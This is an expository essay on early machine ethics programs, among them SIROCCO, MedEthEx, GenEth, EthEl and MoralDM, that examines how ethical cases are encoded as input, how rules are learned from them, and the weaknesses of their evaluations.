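In the board's Case 92-6, a technician at an environmental consulting firm takes samples from drums on a client's property. From experience, he thinks tests would most likely show hazardous waste, which he knows the law would require the firm to report to the authorities. He asks his supervisor, Engineer B, what to do. Engineer B tells him only to document the samples, and explains that the client does other business with the firm. Engineer B then tells the client that the drums contain "questionable material" and suggests removing them. The client hires another firm to take the material away. The board decided that Engineer B should have been more forthright, because in these circumstances his duty to the public came before his duty to the client.

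McLaren and Ashley print a transcription of this case in 14 facts. Several of them lose something that is in the story:

| In the story | In the transcription | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The technician thinks from experience that tests would most likely show hazardous waste | Technician A *believes* that the samples *may be hazardous material* | How likely he thinks it is, and why |
| Engineer B tells him only to document the samples | Engineer B *instructs* Technician A to *record the existence of* the samples | The word "only" |
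| Engineer B gives the client's other business as his reason | No entry | The motive |
| Engineer B tells the client about "questionable material" and suggests removing it | Engineer B *provides limited information to* Client Y *regarding* Client Y Site | What he said, and his suggestion |

The most serious loss in the transcription is probably Engineer B's motive. He seems to have kept quiet to protect his firm's income, and most people would judge him less harshly if he had merely doubted the technician's opinion. The transcription fits both versions. It isn't clear whether the language couldn't record the motive or the encoder left it out.

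The transcription also contains things that are not in the story. Fact 7, that the technician knows the site may be hazardous to safety, is the encoder's inference, though a reasonable one. Fact 12 is that Engineer B *does not inform* the client of the technician's belief. The phrase *provides limited information to* is already a mild criticism, close to what the board later decided. Encoders who add a case to SIROCCO's stock must also record the board's conclusions, so they know how the case came out, unlike an engineer with a new problem. Engineer B might well have chosen *informs* to describe his own conduct.

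### Keeping the encoders consistent

McLaren and Ashley knew that two people could transcribe the same case differently. They list the choices the language leaves open: which facts are relevant, which implied facts to add, whether to split a sentence into several facts, and which of several near-synonyms to pick. They had seen a similar problem in GREBE, an earlier program by Karl Branting for legal disputes over injuries at work. GREBE let users describe a scenario flexibly, and their descriptions varied so much that its method of finding similar cases risked failing.

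Their main remedy was a web site that led the encoder step by step through identifying the actors and objects, writing the facts in rough chronological order, and marking the facts whose ethics were in question. It arranged the vocabulary by category and gave each term advice on its use, pointers to related terms, and links to examples in other cases. The site also had 47 complete transcriptions to imitate. When the encoder submitted a new one, a program checked its structure and syntax and translated it into SIROCCO's internal form. This check could catch a missing time qualifier, but it could not detect that the encoder had left out a fact such as a person's motive.

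By 1999 the case base held 64 cases, about one in six of those the board had published. At least six people across the United States had used the site to add 35 of them, and McLaren and Ashley presumably transcribed many of the rest. They concede that transcribing a case is "by no means easy or quick". Unlike MedEthEx, SIROCCO had no shortage of decided cases, but it lacked people to transcribe them.

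The evidence on vocabulary is more encouraging. Encoders occasionally reported that a term was missing, and McLaren and Ashley added it where they saw fit, but the vocabulary eventually seemed to stop growing. This counts against the worry that gaps would keep turning up. Events in the working life of engineers may be a fairly closed set, at least at the level of hiring, inspecting and informing. The apparent end of growth is weaker evidence about moral features, because a vocabulary can be large enough to retell every case and still leave out what made a case hard, as the missing motive in Case 92-6 illustrates.

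SIROCCO arranges its fact primitives in a hierarchy to guard against the remaining differences between encoders. *Hires the services of* and *employs*, for example, both fall under working as an employed or contract engineer. Two encoders who chose different terms for the same event could still produce cases that match at the higher level. But such a match may be too abstract to mean much, the same problem that Truth-Teller's graders had complained about.

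### How SIROCCO finds related cases

SIROCCO searches in two stages. Stage 1 is quick and coarse. For each case, the program counts how often each fact primitive occurs. To compare two cases, it multiplies their counts for each primitive and adds up the products. Case 92-6 and another of the board's cases, 89-7, have five primitives in common:

2 × 1 (hiring) + 2 × 1 (knowing) + 2 × 2 (informing) + 1 × 1 (instructing) + 1 × 1 (giving limited information) = 10.

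With this score, Case 89-7 ranks fourth among the 63 other cases. The high ranking is appropriate, since McLaren and Ashley consider the case highly relevant, but the score has little to do with why it is relevant. Both cases concern a possible danger, which contributes nothing to the score. The count for Case 92-6 includes only the main verb of each fact, and the hazard appears there only inside facts about what the technician believes, knows or reports. The two counts for informing, which earn the most points, come from the technician telling Engineer B and from Engineer B *not* telling the client, so Stage 1 counts a failure to disclose the same way as a disclosure.

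Stage 2 was meant to be more discriminating by comparing the structure of the cases, concentrating on the most critical facts, their order in time and the types of actors and objects involved. This takes much more computation, so McLaren and Ashley planned to pass it only about ten cases. Stage 2 cannot recover a case that Stage 1 has missed, so they cared more about catching every relevant case in Stage 1 than about excluding irrelevant ones. By 1999 they had fully built Stage 1 and begun on Stage 2.

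To test Stage 1 they needed a measure of how relevant two cases really are to each other. They didn't ask a panel of ethicists, as they had for Truth-Teller. They used the board's own citations, on the grounds that two cases are probably related if the board cited the same provisions of the code in both, or cited one case in the other, or cited a third case in both. For the provisions they combined two proportions. Recall, *R*, is the share of the second case's provisions that the first case also cites, and precision, *P*, is the share of the first case's provisions that the second also cites. The combined score is

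F = (b² + 1)PR / (b²P + R),

where *b* sets how much recall counts relative to precision. Suppose that one case cites four provisions and another cites three, with two in common. Then *P* is 2/4 and *R* is 2/3, and with *b* = 1 the score is 0.57.

McLaren and Ashley judged that Stage 1 worked reasonably well by this standard. The measure takes little effort to apply and does not depend on the program's designers, which makes it better than asking people to grade essays. But it measures agreement with the board's citation habits. Two cases can come under the same broad provision and have little else in common, and the program gets no credit for a useful comparison that the board didn't think of.

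### Principles defined by the cases they were applied to

SIROCCO's most original idea also came from the board's citations. One can define a term *intensionally*, by stating the conditions a thing must meet, or *extensionally*, by listing the things it applies to. The code requires engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public", and nobody has stated conditions from which a program could deduce when this provision applies and what it demands. The board, however, has applied it to many specific cases and explained its decisions. McLaren and Ashley (2000), in *Assessing Relevance with Extensionally Defined Principles and Cases*, propose that such explanations define the principles extensionally over time.

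SIROCCO stores these definitions as *code instantiations*. When transcribing a decided case, encoders link each provision the board applied with the questioned fact, the other critical facts, and the order in which they happened. In Case 92-6, for instance, an encoder could link the duty to the public with Engineer B's limited disclosure and the technician's earlier warning. If a new case contains similar facts in a similar order, the program can suggest the same provision. McLaren and Ashley also named the techniques that the board repeatedly used to deal with principles. In Case 92-6, the board used "Define Code Superiority" when it ranked the duty to the public above the duty to the client.

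This partly answers Ross's doubt that any rule could lead from duties to a verdict, because it needs no such rule, only a body of people who keep deciding cases and giving reasons. The definitions can grow with every new opinion, and unlike a list of duty scores, they keep the connection between a principle and the facts. But a provision that the board has seldom applied has hardly any definition, and a new kind of case may resemble nothing on record. The definitions also depend on what the encoder chooses to record, so if nobody transcribes motives, the program's definition of a principle cannot include them.

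McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, tested whether the links were useful by running an ablation experiment, which compared SIROCCO with a copy that lacked them. The complete program was better at predicting which principles and past cases were relevant to a new problem. It also outperformed a full-text retrieval program, which searched without the links and citations.

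The encoding therefore helped. The ablation is the more informative comparison because it isolates the information that linked principles to facts. The win over full-text search is harder to interpret because the search program lacked both the transcriptions and the board's citations. Citations are easy to copy from an opinion, and a search program that used them might have closed part of the gap with almost no extra work. The comparison also doesn't show whether SIROCCO's advantage would justify transcribing several hundred more opinions by hand. Anyone can now search a database of the board's opinions by subject, keyword, year or section of the code, so an engineer with a problem has a free alternative that takes a few minutes.

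### Why neither program gives a verdict

In *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning*, McLaren (2006) looked back on both programs and called reasoning about ethical problems "as difficult a task as there is" for AI. He noted that people do not agree on which ethical theory is best, and he thought all the theories are hard to program without simplifying assumptions and subjective interpretation. He added that the beliefs and principles behind people's ethical decisions vary a great deal, that nobody fully understands them, and that they are often bound up with religion.

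Both programs support his point about simplification and interpretation. Sorting every reason for honesty or silence under four types is a simplifying assumption, and encoding what Engineer B said as *provides limited information to* is an interpretation. More detailed input still required both, and it gave the encoder more places to interpret.

McLaren and Ashley deliberately designed Truth-Teller not to decide whether Victor should tell his client, and SIROCCO not to decide whether an engineer acted wrongly. They regarded practical ethics, like law, as a field in which people can argue for a decision but cannot prove it correct, so they built Truth-Teller to find arguments and aimed for SIROCCO to identify information that would help someone analyse a new case. They hoped to offer SIROCCO to engineers and students as a way to explore the board's past decisions, and to make it part of a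 tutoring program. They also pointed out that an ethical problem, unlike a lawsuit, may have more than two possible outcomes.

I think it was wise to design SIROCCO to retrieve past cases instead of deciding new ones, because encoding a case loses detail. A verdict based on the encoded case ignores whatever the encoding left out, and the user may never find out. An engineer referred to Case 92-6 can read the board's own account, which still includes the client's other business and the "questionable material." The encoding only has to be good enough to find the right case, which is much easier than making it good enough to decide one.

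But the choice did not make the programs easier to use. An engineer who wanted SIROCCO's help had to transcribe the new problem with the same 190 fact primitives as the people who built the case base, and do it well enough for the search to work. Doctors had objected to MYCIN when it required less work of them. An engineer who has turned a problem into 14 facts, put them in order and marked the questionable ones has probably done a good part of the thinking that the program was supposed to support. For a student, that thinking may be the point of the exercise, so teaching is a more promising use of the program than helping engineers.

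## MedEthEx and GenEth: duties scored by hand

Unlike Truth-Teller and SIROCCO, MedEthEx and its successor GenEth give a verdict, and they compute it from much less input, a few whole numbers for each action. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, built both programs, the earlier one with Chris Armen. *MedEthEx* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen 2006) presents the earlier program as a prototype adviser for health care workers.

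MedEthEx handles only refusals of treatment by competent adults, and it scores accepting the refusal and trying again on harm, benefit and autonomy. (METHAD, a later program by Meier, Hein and colleagues, in *METHAD*, advises on a range of hospital dilemmas.)

### Eighteen possible cases

MedEthEx receives six numbers, but the three for trying again add no information to the three for accepting the refusal. On the duty to avoid harm, accepting scores −2 if it will probably lead to severe harm that could have been prevented, −1 if it will lead to some harm, and 0 if there is no harm to prevent. Trying again gets the same number with the opposite sign. The duty to do good is scored the same way, with improvements to the patient's quality of life in place of harm. On autonomy, trying again always scores −1, while accepting scores +2 if the worker believes the decision is fully autonomous and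 +1 if not.

The encoder therefore chooses only among three levels of harm, three levels of benefit and two levels of autonomy. That allows 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 cases, and every patient who refuses a treatment has to fit into one of them. A patient who has misunderstood one detail of the treatment and a patient in too much pain to think both get +1 for autonomy.

The team trained the program on four of the 18 cases. Two are the refusals of antibiotics and of chemotherapy. In the third, a patient with a virus that must run its course turns down a drug that would ease some of his symptoms, because he has heard untrue rumours that it is unsafe. In the fourth, a man with a large noncancerous growth on his face refuses simple and safe surgery. The growth has damaged his career and social life, but he has resigned himself to being an outcast. His doctor believes he is refusing out of depression.

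For each duty, the program uses the right action's score minus the other action's score. A positive difference means that the duty favours the right action.

| Refusal | Right action | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic, on religious grounds | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| Drug for viral symptoms, because of false rumours | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Chemotherapy, by a man who denies he has cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
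| Facial surgery, out of depression | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

MedEthEx also uses each case in reverse, with all the signs changed, as an example of a wrong choice. It then searches for a rule that covers every right example and no wrong one. The rule is a set of clauses, and each clause sets a minimum for each of the three differences. One action beats another if the differences between them meet all the minimums of at least one clause. As Anderson and colleagues report, the program learned four clauses:

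| Clause | Harm at least | Benefit at least | Autonomy at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | −4 | −2 |
| 4 | −4 | 3 | −2 |

No difference can be lower than −4, so a minimum of −4 has no effect and clause 1 depends on autonomy alone. Accepting a fully autonomous refusal always meets the clause, however much harm follows. For the other refusals, the team sums up the rule by saying that the worker should try again if accepting would lead to any harm or to a severe loss of benefit. All nine answers for these refusals fit in a small table.

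| If the refusal is not fully autonomous | No benefit lost | Some benefit lost | Great benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | Accept | Accept | Try again |
| Some harm | Try again | Try again | Try again |
| Severe harm | Try again | Try again | Try again |

The answers to the 14 cases outside the training set agreed with the judgments in Buchanan and Brock's book.

No weighted sum of the duties could have given the right answers in all four training cases. If the weights of harm, benefit and autonomy are *n*, *b* and *a*, then trying again with the chemotherapy patient is right only if 2*n* + 2*b* − 2*a* is above zero, so *n* + *b* must be greater than *a*. Accepting the refusal of antibiotics is right only if −4*n* − 4*b* + 3*a* is above zero, so *n* + *b* must be less than three-quarters of *a*. The other two cases require *a* to be positive, and no positive *a* satisfies both conditions.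 Full autonomy works here as a threshold that no amount of harm outweighs, so the team chose a method that learns clauses instead of weights.

Anderson and colleagues based their procedure on the philosopher John Rawls's proposal to form principles from judgments about particular cases, test them on further cases and revise whichever fits badly. They find the resulting rule philosophically interesting because it supports Ross's view that avoiding harm is more binding than doing good. But the ethicists' verdicts already contained that ranking, since they had accepted a refusal that deprived the patient of a small benefit and challenged one that also did him some harm. The program turned their verdicts into an explicit rule that others can inspect and dispute, which is useful, but with only 18 cases an ethicist could have filled in the whole table by hand.

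### How one score changes the answer

For the chemotherapy patient, the differences in favour of trying again are (2, 2, −2). They meet clause 3, because 2 is at least 1, 2 is at least −4, and −2 equals the minimum for autonomy, so the program's answer is to try again.

Suppose a second doctor, who has treated the man for years, encodes the same refusal. When he insists that he has no cancer, she takes him to mean that he has had enough of hospitals and wants to go home. She judges the refusal fully autonomous, so accepting it scores +2 on autonomy instead of +1. The differences in favour of trying again become (2, 2, −3), and no clause allows an autonomy difference as low as −3. The differences in favour of accepting are (−2, −2, 3), which meet clause 1, so the program now recommends accepting the refusal.

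The two doctors agree on the medical facts and the rule, and differ only about the patient's state of mind. The chemotherapy case is not unusual in this respect, because in seven of the nine combinations of harm and benefit, the autonomy score alone determines whether to accept the patient's decision or try again.

The answer can also depend on whether an effect is scored as a benefit or as protection from harm. The team scored the drug for viral symptoms as a small benefit and as no protection from harm. The differences in favour of trying again are then (0, 2, −2), which meet no clause, so the doctor should accept the refusal. But another encoder could reasonably count the untreated symptoms as a harm that the drug prevents. The differences would then be (2, 0, −2), which meet clause 3, so the doctor should try again. The team's definitions don't settle which encoding is right, because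 relieving symptoms prevents some harm and also improves the patient's quality of life.

MedEthEx's interface helps health care workers choose the numbers by asking a small network of questions for each duty, built from what ethicists know about this dilemma. Each answer leads to another question, a request for more information or a duty intensity. Anderson and colleagues thought that these workers would usually have the information to judge whether a duty is involved and how strongly. The questions probably make users more consistent, but the article reports no test of whether two workers who interview the same patient end up with the same numbers.

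Each duty's level also reflects the effect's intensity, its duration and the number of people affected, which the team had "initially combined". This causes few problems for one patient's refusal, since it nearly always affects only one person.

### GenEth: adding features when cases conflict

MedEthEx has a fixed list of duties. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that starts with none. An ethicist enters a type of dilemma with two possible actions, then adds cases one at a time. For each case, the ethicist names the features that matter, to what degree each action has them, and which action is right. The program then infers a duty to maximize each feature present in the right action and a duty to minimize each feature present in the wrong one.

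GenEth can also detect some gaps in its own vocabulary. If two cases have the same scores but opposite right answers, either one of the answers is wrong or the scores leave out a relevant difference. If the answers are correct, the ethicist has to add a feature that separates the two cases or widen the scale of an existing one.

Anderson and Anderson illustrate the program with assisted driving. A driver is speeding, leaving his lane or about to hit something, and an automated system must either take control or leave the driver alone. These are their six cases, with the differences in favour of the right action:

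| Case | Right action | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Driver weaves in and out of his lane with nothing ahead | Take control | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Driver speeds to a hospital with a passenger | Leave | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 4. Driver brakes for a hay bale with a vehicle close behind | Take control | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
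| 5. Driver goes far above the speed limit for no apparent reason | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| 6. Driver approaches a person without braking | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose the vocabulary had only the features of the first two cases (collision, lane and autonomy). Taking control would have the differences (0, 0, −2) in both Case 5, where it is right, and Case 1, where it is wrong. GenEth would detect the contradiction, and the ethicist would have to add a feature for speed. This improves on MedEthEx, because the cases reveal a missing feature.

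But it only works when the right pair of cases is present. With the same three features, the drive to the hospital in Case 3 looks exactly like Case 1 and has the same right answer, so nothing would seem to be missing. In the published example, the ethicist added speed and harm at that point without a contradiction to prompt it. GenEth would detect that contagion matters only if someone entered two refusals with equal scores, one involving a contagious infection, and gave them opposite answers. Someone who thought of entering that pair would probably already know that contagion matters.

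GenEth does not check whether the scores are sensible either. In Case 4, being hit from behind after braking for a bale of hay scores −2 on harm, the maximum violation. In Case 6, running into a person scores only −1. Most people would reverse these scores, but the program accepts them because both cases have the right answer.

### When each action beats the other

From the six cases, GenEth learned a driving rule with five clauses. One action beats another if at least one of these holds:

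- it is better at staying in lane by at least 1;
- it is better at preventing collisions by at least 1;
- it is better at preventing harm to people by at least 1;
- it is better at keeping to the speed limit by at least 1, and not worse on harm by more than 1;
- it is not worse by more than 1 on any of lane, autonomy, speed and harm.

Suppose a driver is heading straight toward a person standing in the road, and the lane to one side is empty. The system can leave the driver in control, or it can take over and swerve. Leaving the driver in control scores −1 on collision, +1 on lane, +1 on autonomy and −1 on harm. Swerving scores the opposite on each, and speed makes no difference.

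The differences in favour of swerving are (2, −2, −2, 0, 2), so swerving wins by the collision clause. The differences in favour of leaving the driver alone are (−2, 2, 2, 0, −2), so leaving the driver alone wins by the lane clause, and each action beats the other. GenEth begins its learning with a rule on which every action beats every other, which Anderson and Anderson describe as making all actions equally preferable. On that reading, the driving rule makes running the person over as good as swerving.

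Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, let a system choose any of the actions that tie for best. In *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), an interview, Michael Anderson suggests picking either action when a conflict between duties is close and time runs out. That is sensible when two options really are about equally good, but here the tie comes from having too few cases.

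The lane clause has no condition about people because GenEth removes as little as possible from its starting rule, raising a minimum only as far as needed to exclude a wrong example. The actions differ in lane keeping only in Case 2, where staying in lane was right. GenEth had no case in which staying in lane was wrong, so it learned that staying in lane is always enough.

Ties like this are common under the rule, even though it fits all its training cases perfectly. On the scales that the six cases produced, the five differences can combine in 9 × 5 × 5 × 9 × 9 = 18,225 ways. In 12,995 of them, about 71 percent, each action beats the other, which leaves the choice undecided. Many of these combinations would seldom or never occur on a road, so the share of ties in real situations could be quite different.

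Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that the rule comes from relatively few cases and does not cover everything an assisted driving system should do, and they expect more cases to refine it. The software can suggest what kind of case to add next. Their reply is fair, and entering the swerving case would break that particular tie.

The repair might not extend to many other cases, though. GenEth could exclude the wrong answer by adding a condition to the lane clause that the action must not be worse on collision by more than 1. Suppose an encoder then scores the next pedestrian the way the ethicist scored the person in Case 6, as harm rather than collision. The differences in favour of leaving the driver alone are now (0, 2, 2, 0, −2), which still meet the lane clause, so the tie returns. One more case would fix that too, but somebody has to notice the problem each time.

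On MedEthEx's full scale, each added duty also multiplies the number of combinations of duty values by nine. A clause covers many combinations, so the ethicists don't need to enter a case for each one, but they do have to find the combinations where a clause is wrong. This was easy for MedEthEx because only 18 combinations could occur and the team could check them all, whereas a driving program has no comparably short list of combinations to check.

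### The Ethical Turing Test

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth with what they call an Ethical Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine's intelligence by comparing its answers with a person's. In their version, an ethicist and the program answer the same dilemmas, and the program passes if a significant number of its answers match the ethicist's. They used 28 multiple-choice questions from four areas: reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. GenEth had learned a separate rule for each area.

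Five ethicists gave 140 answers, and 123 of those (88 percent) matched the program's. On every question, most of the ethicists agreed with the program, and on 17 questions all of them did. Since GenEth's dilemmas offer two actions, guessing would have matched about half the time. So a few features can be enough to reproduce ethicists' answers within a narrow area.

The 88 percent agreement between GenEth and the five ethicists is weaker evidence than it appears. About 60 percent of the questions were cases on which GenEth had been trained, so it was bound to give the answers it had learned from the ethicists' consensus. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program on all 28 questions. The other four disagreed with it on three, three, four and seven questions, so their agreement was 95 of 112 answers, or 85 percent.

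The ethicists disagreed most about treatment refusals, the dilemma MedEthEx was built for, even though the team had chosen medicine partly for its consensus. Anderson and Anderson reply that an autonomous system is less likely to work on something so sensitive, and that agreement was clearer in the three areas better suited to machines. That may be true, but it also means the experts agreed least in the area where a program most needed good ethical judgment.

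They also believe that agreement would improve by "simply rewording test questions to more pointedly reflect the ethical features involved". Some rewording is reasonable, since one driving question describes the driver only as "mildly exceeding the speed limit" and the ethicists may have imagined different roads. But a question worded around the features already includes the encoder's judgments. If the ethicists read that the chemotherapy patient's refusal is not fully autonomous and will do him some harm, they would hardly need to think about the man. Agreement might rise without any change to the program, because the test would no longer cover the step from story to features. A better test would have several people encode the same stories and compare their answers.

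### EthEl: intensities from a doctor's prescription

The Andersons were better able to avoid hand scoring with EthEl, a program that reminds elderly patients to take their medication. If a patient refuses, EthEl must decide whether to accept this or notify an overseer, such as a doctor. The Andersons treated this as the same kind of dilemma as a patient refusing treatment, except that the alternative to accepting the refusal was notifying the overseer rather than trying again to persuade the patient. EthEl could therefore use the rule that MedEthEx had learned. They also put EthEl into a Nao, a small humanoid robot, and believed it was the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle.

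For each medication, a doctor enters the time of the dose, the most harm that missing it could do (none, some or considerable), the number of hours until that harm occurs, the most good the drug could do, and the number of hours until that good is lost. The program uses these entries to raise or lower the duty scores as time passes.

If missing a dose does considerable harm (a level of 2) after eight hours, and the harm builds up evenly, it reaches 0.5 after two hours. Notifying then scores +0.5 for preventing harm and not notifying scores −0.5. The difference is 1, the minimum in clause 3, so EthEl calls the overseer, provided that the autonomy difference is at least −2. A painkiller that wears off quickly would lead to a call sooner, and a vitamin pill might never lead to one.

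Anderson and Anderson imagine how this would work in a care home. A resident who is deep in conversation puts off taking a drug that would make him more comfortable, and the robot accepts the delay. Later he ignores a second reminder, and according to his doctor he will soon be in serious pain without the drug. The robot explains this to him, gets no response and goes to find a nurse.

This is a much better arrangement than scoring each refusal by hand. The doctor encodes each prescription once, mostly using ordinary medical knowledge such as how many hours a drug lasts. In this respect EthEl resembles R1 and DENDRAL, whose input also arrived nearly ready for use. Somebody still has to decide whether a missed dose does "some" or "considerable" harm, but a doctor is well placed to do that.

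Judging how autonomous a refusal is remains hard, because the doctor's entries don't describe why a patient refuses. Under the MedEthEx rule, trying again can never beat accepting a fully autonomous refusal, so EthEl could never notify anyone about a refusal it scored that way. For the robot to call for help at all, its designers must have treated refusals as less than fully autonomous. This is a reasonable default for a resident who is busy talking, and a call to a nurse is a small intrusion, but it would be a poor default for the man whose religion forbids medication.

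A later version of the robot chose among six actions, including charging its battery, looking for tasks and warning a patient who refuses medication. It scored each action on seven duties, partly from sensor readings such as the battery level and whether anyone was moving. Sensors can supply such readings continuously and with little effort, but they can't measure a patient's understanding of his illness in the same way.

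### An objection to relying on ethicists' intuition

In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018), Hooker and Kim argue that the Andersons' method relies too heavily on what ethicists find intuitively right. An intuition is not an argument, and experiments show that irrelevant features can sway people's intuitions. Hooker and Kim think professional ethicists do no better than other people, although they admit that the research they cite compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour and does not test their intuitions directly. They also find it odd to build machines because human judgment is unreliable and then train them on human judgment.

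Their criticism of the autonomy scores bears more directly on encoding. They consider a patient who puts off a drug that would make him slightly more comfortable. In their reconstruction of the Andersons' scoring, notifying the overseer gets (0, 1, −2) and not notifying gets (0, −1, 2), so the right answer is not to notify. Hooker and Kim deny that notifying violates the patient's autonomy at all, because on their account a violation means interfering with what someone plans to do. The patient may prefer that nobody finds out, but he has no plan that notifying would interfere with. If notifying took away privileges he intended to use, it could be a violation, unless he had given informed consent to the arrangement beforehand.

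Whether they are right depends on what autonomy is, which philosophers have not settled, so the two sides could agree on every fact about the patient and still enter different scores. The choice of scores can change the result of the MedEthEx rule. If autonomy scores 0 for both actions, the differences in favour of notifying are (0, 2, 0) and those in favour of not notifying are (0, −2, 0). Both meet clause 2, so each action beats the other, and the rule no longer decides the case.

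Hooker and Kim also argue that the scoring fails when many people are affected. Suppose a company sends an innocent manager to prison by testifying falsely against her, and ten thousand shareholders each gain one point. To keep the rule from approving, the violation of her autonomy would have to score −10,001, although −2 would be enough if there were only one shareholder. It makes no sense for the manager's autonomy to matter more because more people would profit from violating it.

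This objection depends on the program adding up the scores, which MedEthEx does not do. Under clause 1, respect for a fully autonomous decision takes priority over any amount of benefit. But the example exposes a weakness in the scale. Because levels stop at 2 and have to account for the number of people affected, they cannot distinguish a large benefit to ten people from the same benefit to ten thousand, a difference that matters in some dilemmas.

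Hooker and Kim propose testing an agent's reasons for acting instead of scoring duties. In one test, the reasons must still make sense if everyone who has them acts the same way. Their method needs an encoder too, and the wording can again change the answer. They describe an ambulance driver who turns on his siren because he is late for a meeting with his boss. If his reason is that he is late for his boss in heavy traffic, it passes, because this happens so rarely that he could get away with it even if every driver did the same. If his reason is that it is important to be on time, it fails, because the city would soon crack down. Hooker and Kim sensibly require the most general description that is true of the driver's reasoning, but they acknowledge that people must identify such descriptions before the tests can begin.

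### The Andersons' defence of narrow domains

The Andersons think machines should not make decisions where ethicists have no consensus. They argue that this restricts machines less than it seems to, because people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat each other. When ethicists do disagree, GenEth can help show whether they see different features in a case, score the same features differently, or weigh them differently. Hooker and Kim reply that a machine may face situations in which it has to choose, since doing nothing is also a choice. EthEl can refer a difficult case to a nurse, but a car heading for a pedestrian has to act without referring the decision to anyone.

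By 2021 Susan Anderson had relaxed the restriction for driverless cars. She says in the interview that she and Michael Anderson had until recently opposed letting machines act on their own where lives are at stake. She now thinks driverless cars would cause fewer deaths than human drivers, and that the public might accept them if the majority helped decide what the cars should do when someone is likely to die. This is a practical compromise, but it replaces expert consensus with a vote in cases where the experts cannot agree.

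The interviewers also asked how any finite list of features could let a machine recognize every situation that calls for ethical thought. Susan Anderson replied that, for the foreseeable future, machines will work in particular domains with a limited number of relevant features. She added that a machine never has to recognize an ethical situation, because it can apply its principle to every action, however trivial. Michael Anderson thought the set of relevant features is probably finite, and noted that people have finite minds and make mistakes too.

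Running every action through the principle solves the problem of recognizing ethical situations, but it doesn't help with missing features, since the machine would check each action against the same incomplete list. Limiting the domain does help with missing features, as EthEl shows. A designer can think through nearly everything that matters when a patient misses a dose, and a nurse can deal with the rest.

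Each new domain needs its own features, cases and ethicists. The MedEthEx rule carried over to EthEl because both dilemmas involve the same three duties, but little of it would be useful in search and rescue. In the interview, Michael Anderson doubts that anyone could ever guarantee ethical behaviour from deep learning on data that nobody has vetted. With GenEth, an ethicist approves every case, and anyone can trace a decision back to the clause and the cases behind it. This vetting also keeps the collection small, because for each case an expert must choose the features, score both actions and be confident that other ethicists would agree.

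## MoralDM: letting a program read the story

Every program described so far needed a person to turn the story into input. A group around the computer scientist Kenneth Forbus at Northwestern University tried to have a language system do part of that work. *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008) describes MoralDM, which starts from a dilemma in simple English. Unlike MedEthEx, MoralDM models how people decide, so its makers count an answer as correct if most participants in a psychology experiment gave the same one.

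The psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron studied sacred values, which people refuse to trade whatever the consequences. They told participants about a convoy taking food to a refugee camp during a famine. Sending it to a larger camp instead would save 1,000 people there, but 100 people in the first camp would die. Participants tended not to divert the convoy.

### Tailorability

Researchers who simulate human thinking usually code the stories by hand. Dehghani and colleagues object that this is slow and allows *tailorability*, the possibility that researchers chose a representation because it made a particular example work instead of following the same conventions throughout. This can happen without dishonesty. If the program diverts the convoy and the participants did not, the researcher will probably recheck the encoding and may well find something to correct, but researchers seldom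 recheck an encoding that produced the right answer.

The same worry applies to every hand-encoded program, because its agreement with experts on a few cases may come partly from encoders who knew the answers. MedEthEx's answer about the drug for viral symptoms depended on how its builders scored the relief, and SIROCCO's encoders knew how the board had decided the cases they transcribed.

Forbus's group therefore wanted a program to do the encoding by fixed conventions. *Machine Reading as a Cognitive Science Research Instrument* (Forbus, Lockwood and colleagues, 2007) had already proposed this for simulations in general, with moral dilemmas as one of three projects. The group's language system, EA NLU, also prepared input for models of how people assign blame. It took its vocabulary from Cyc, and nobody had designed that vocabulary to make MoralDM give the right answers.

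### From the famine story to predicates

EA NLU could not read the original text, so a person first rewrote it in simplified English that the system could parse. The new version has four short sentences. It omits the remark that airplanes cannot be used and does not state that the second camp is larger. Tomai (2009), in *A Pragmatic Approach to Computational Narrative Understanding*, explains that the early rewrites left out details with no bearing on the choice as MoralDM models it.

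Some of those details could matter to people. In another of Ritov and Baron's scenarios, a logging company offers to give up 1,000 square miles of old-growth forest in exchange for 100 square miles of similar land in a national park. The rewritten version omits the old growth and the park, although a participant might well hold a national park sacred.

The rewriter also added cues. All twelve of the rewritten scenarios that Tomai prints for MoralDM contain the phrase "You can save them by" or "You can save it by", while only three of the originals use the word "save". EA NLU relies on this word to infer that the person would prevent the harm mentioned earlier. So the worry about tailorability partly moves to the rewriting, since the rewriter knew what MoralDM needed. There is much less room for tailoring here, though, because anyone can compare a short English scenario with its rewritten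 version.

Next, EA NLU listed the possible readings of each sentence and a person chose among them. The first sentence, about a convoy of trucks taking food to a camp during a famine in Africa, raised five questions:

- how the trucks relate to the convoy;
- whether "trucks" means vehicles or truck drivers;
- whether "transporting" means moving goods or transmitting something;
- whether "to a refugee camp" belongs to the transporting or to the food;
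- whether "in Africa" belongs to the famine or to the transporting.

These have two or three options each, which allows up to 108 combinations. In *EA NLU*, Tomai and Forbus (2009) count between 16 and 27 ambiguities in each of four scenarios, including four or five about words such as "them", which the system resolved without help. Most of the questions have an obvious answer, so a person who picks from the list has far less freedom than one who thinks up reasons for Truth-Teller.

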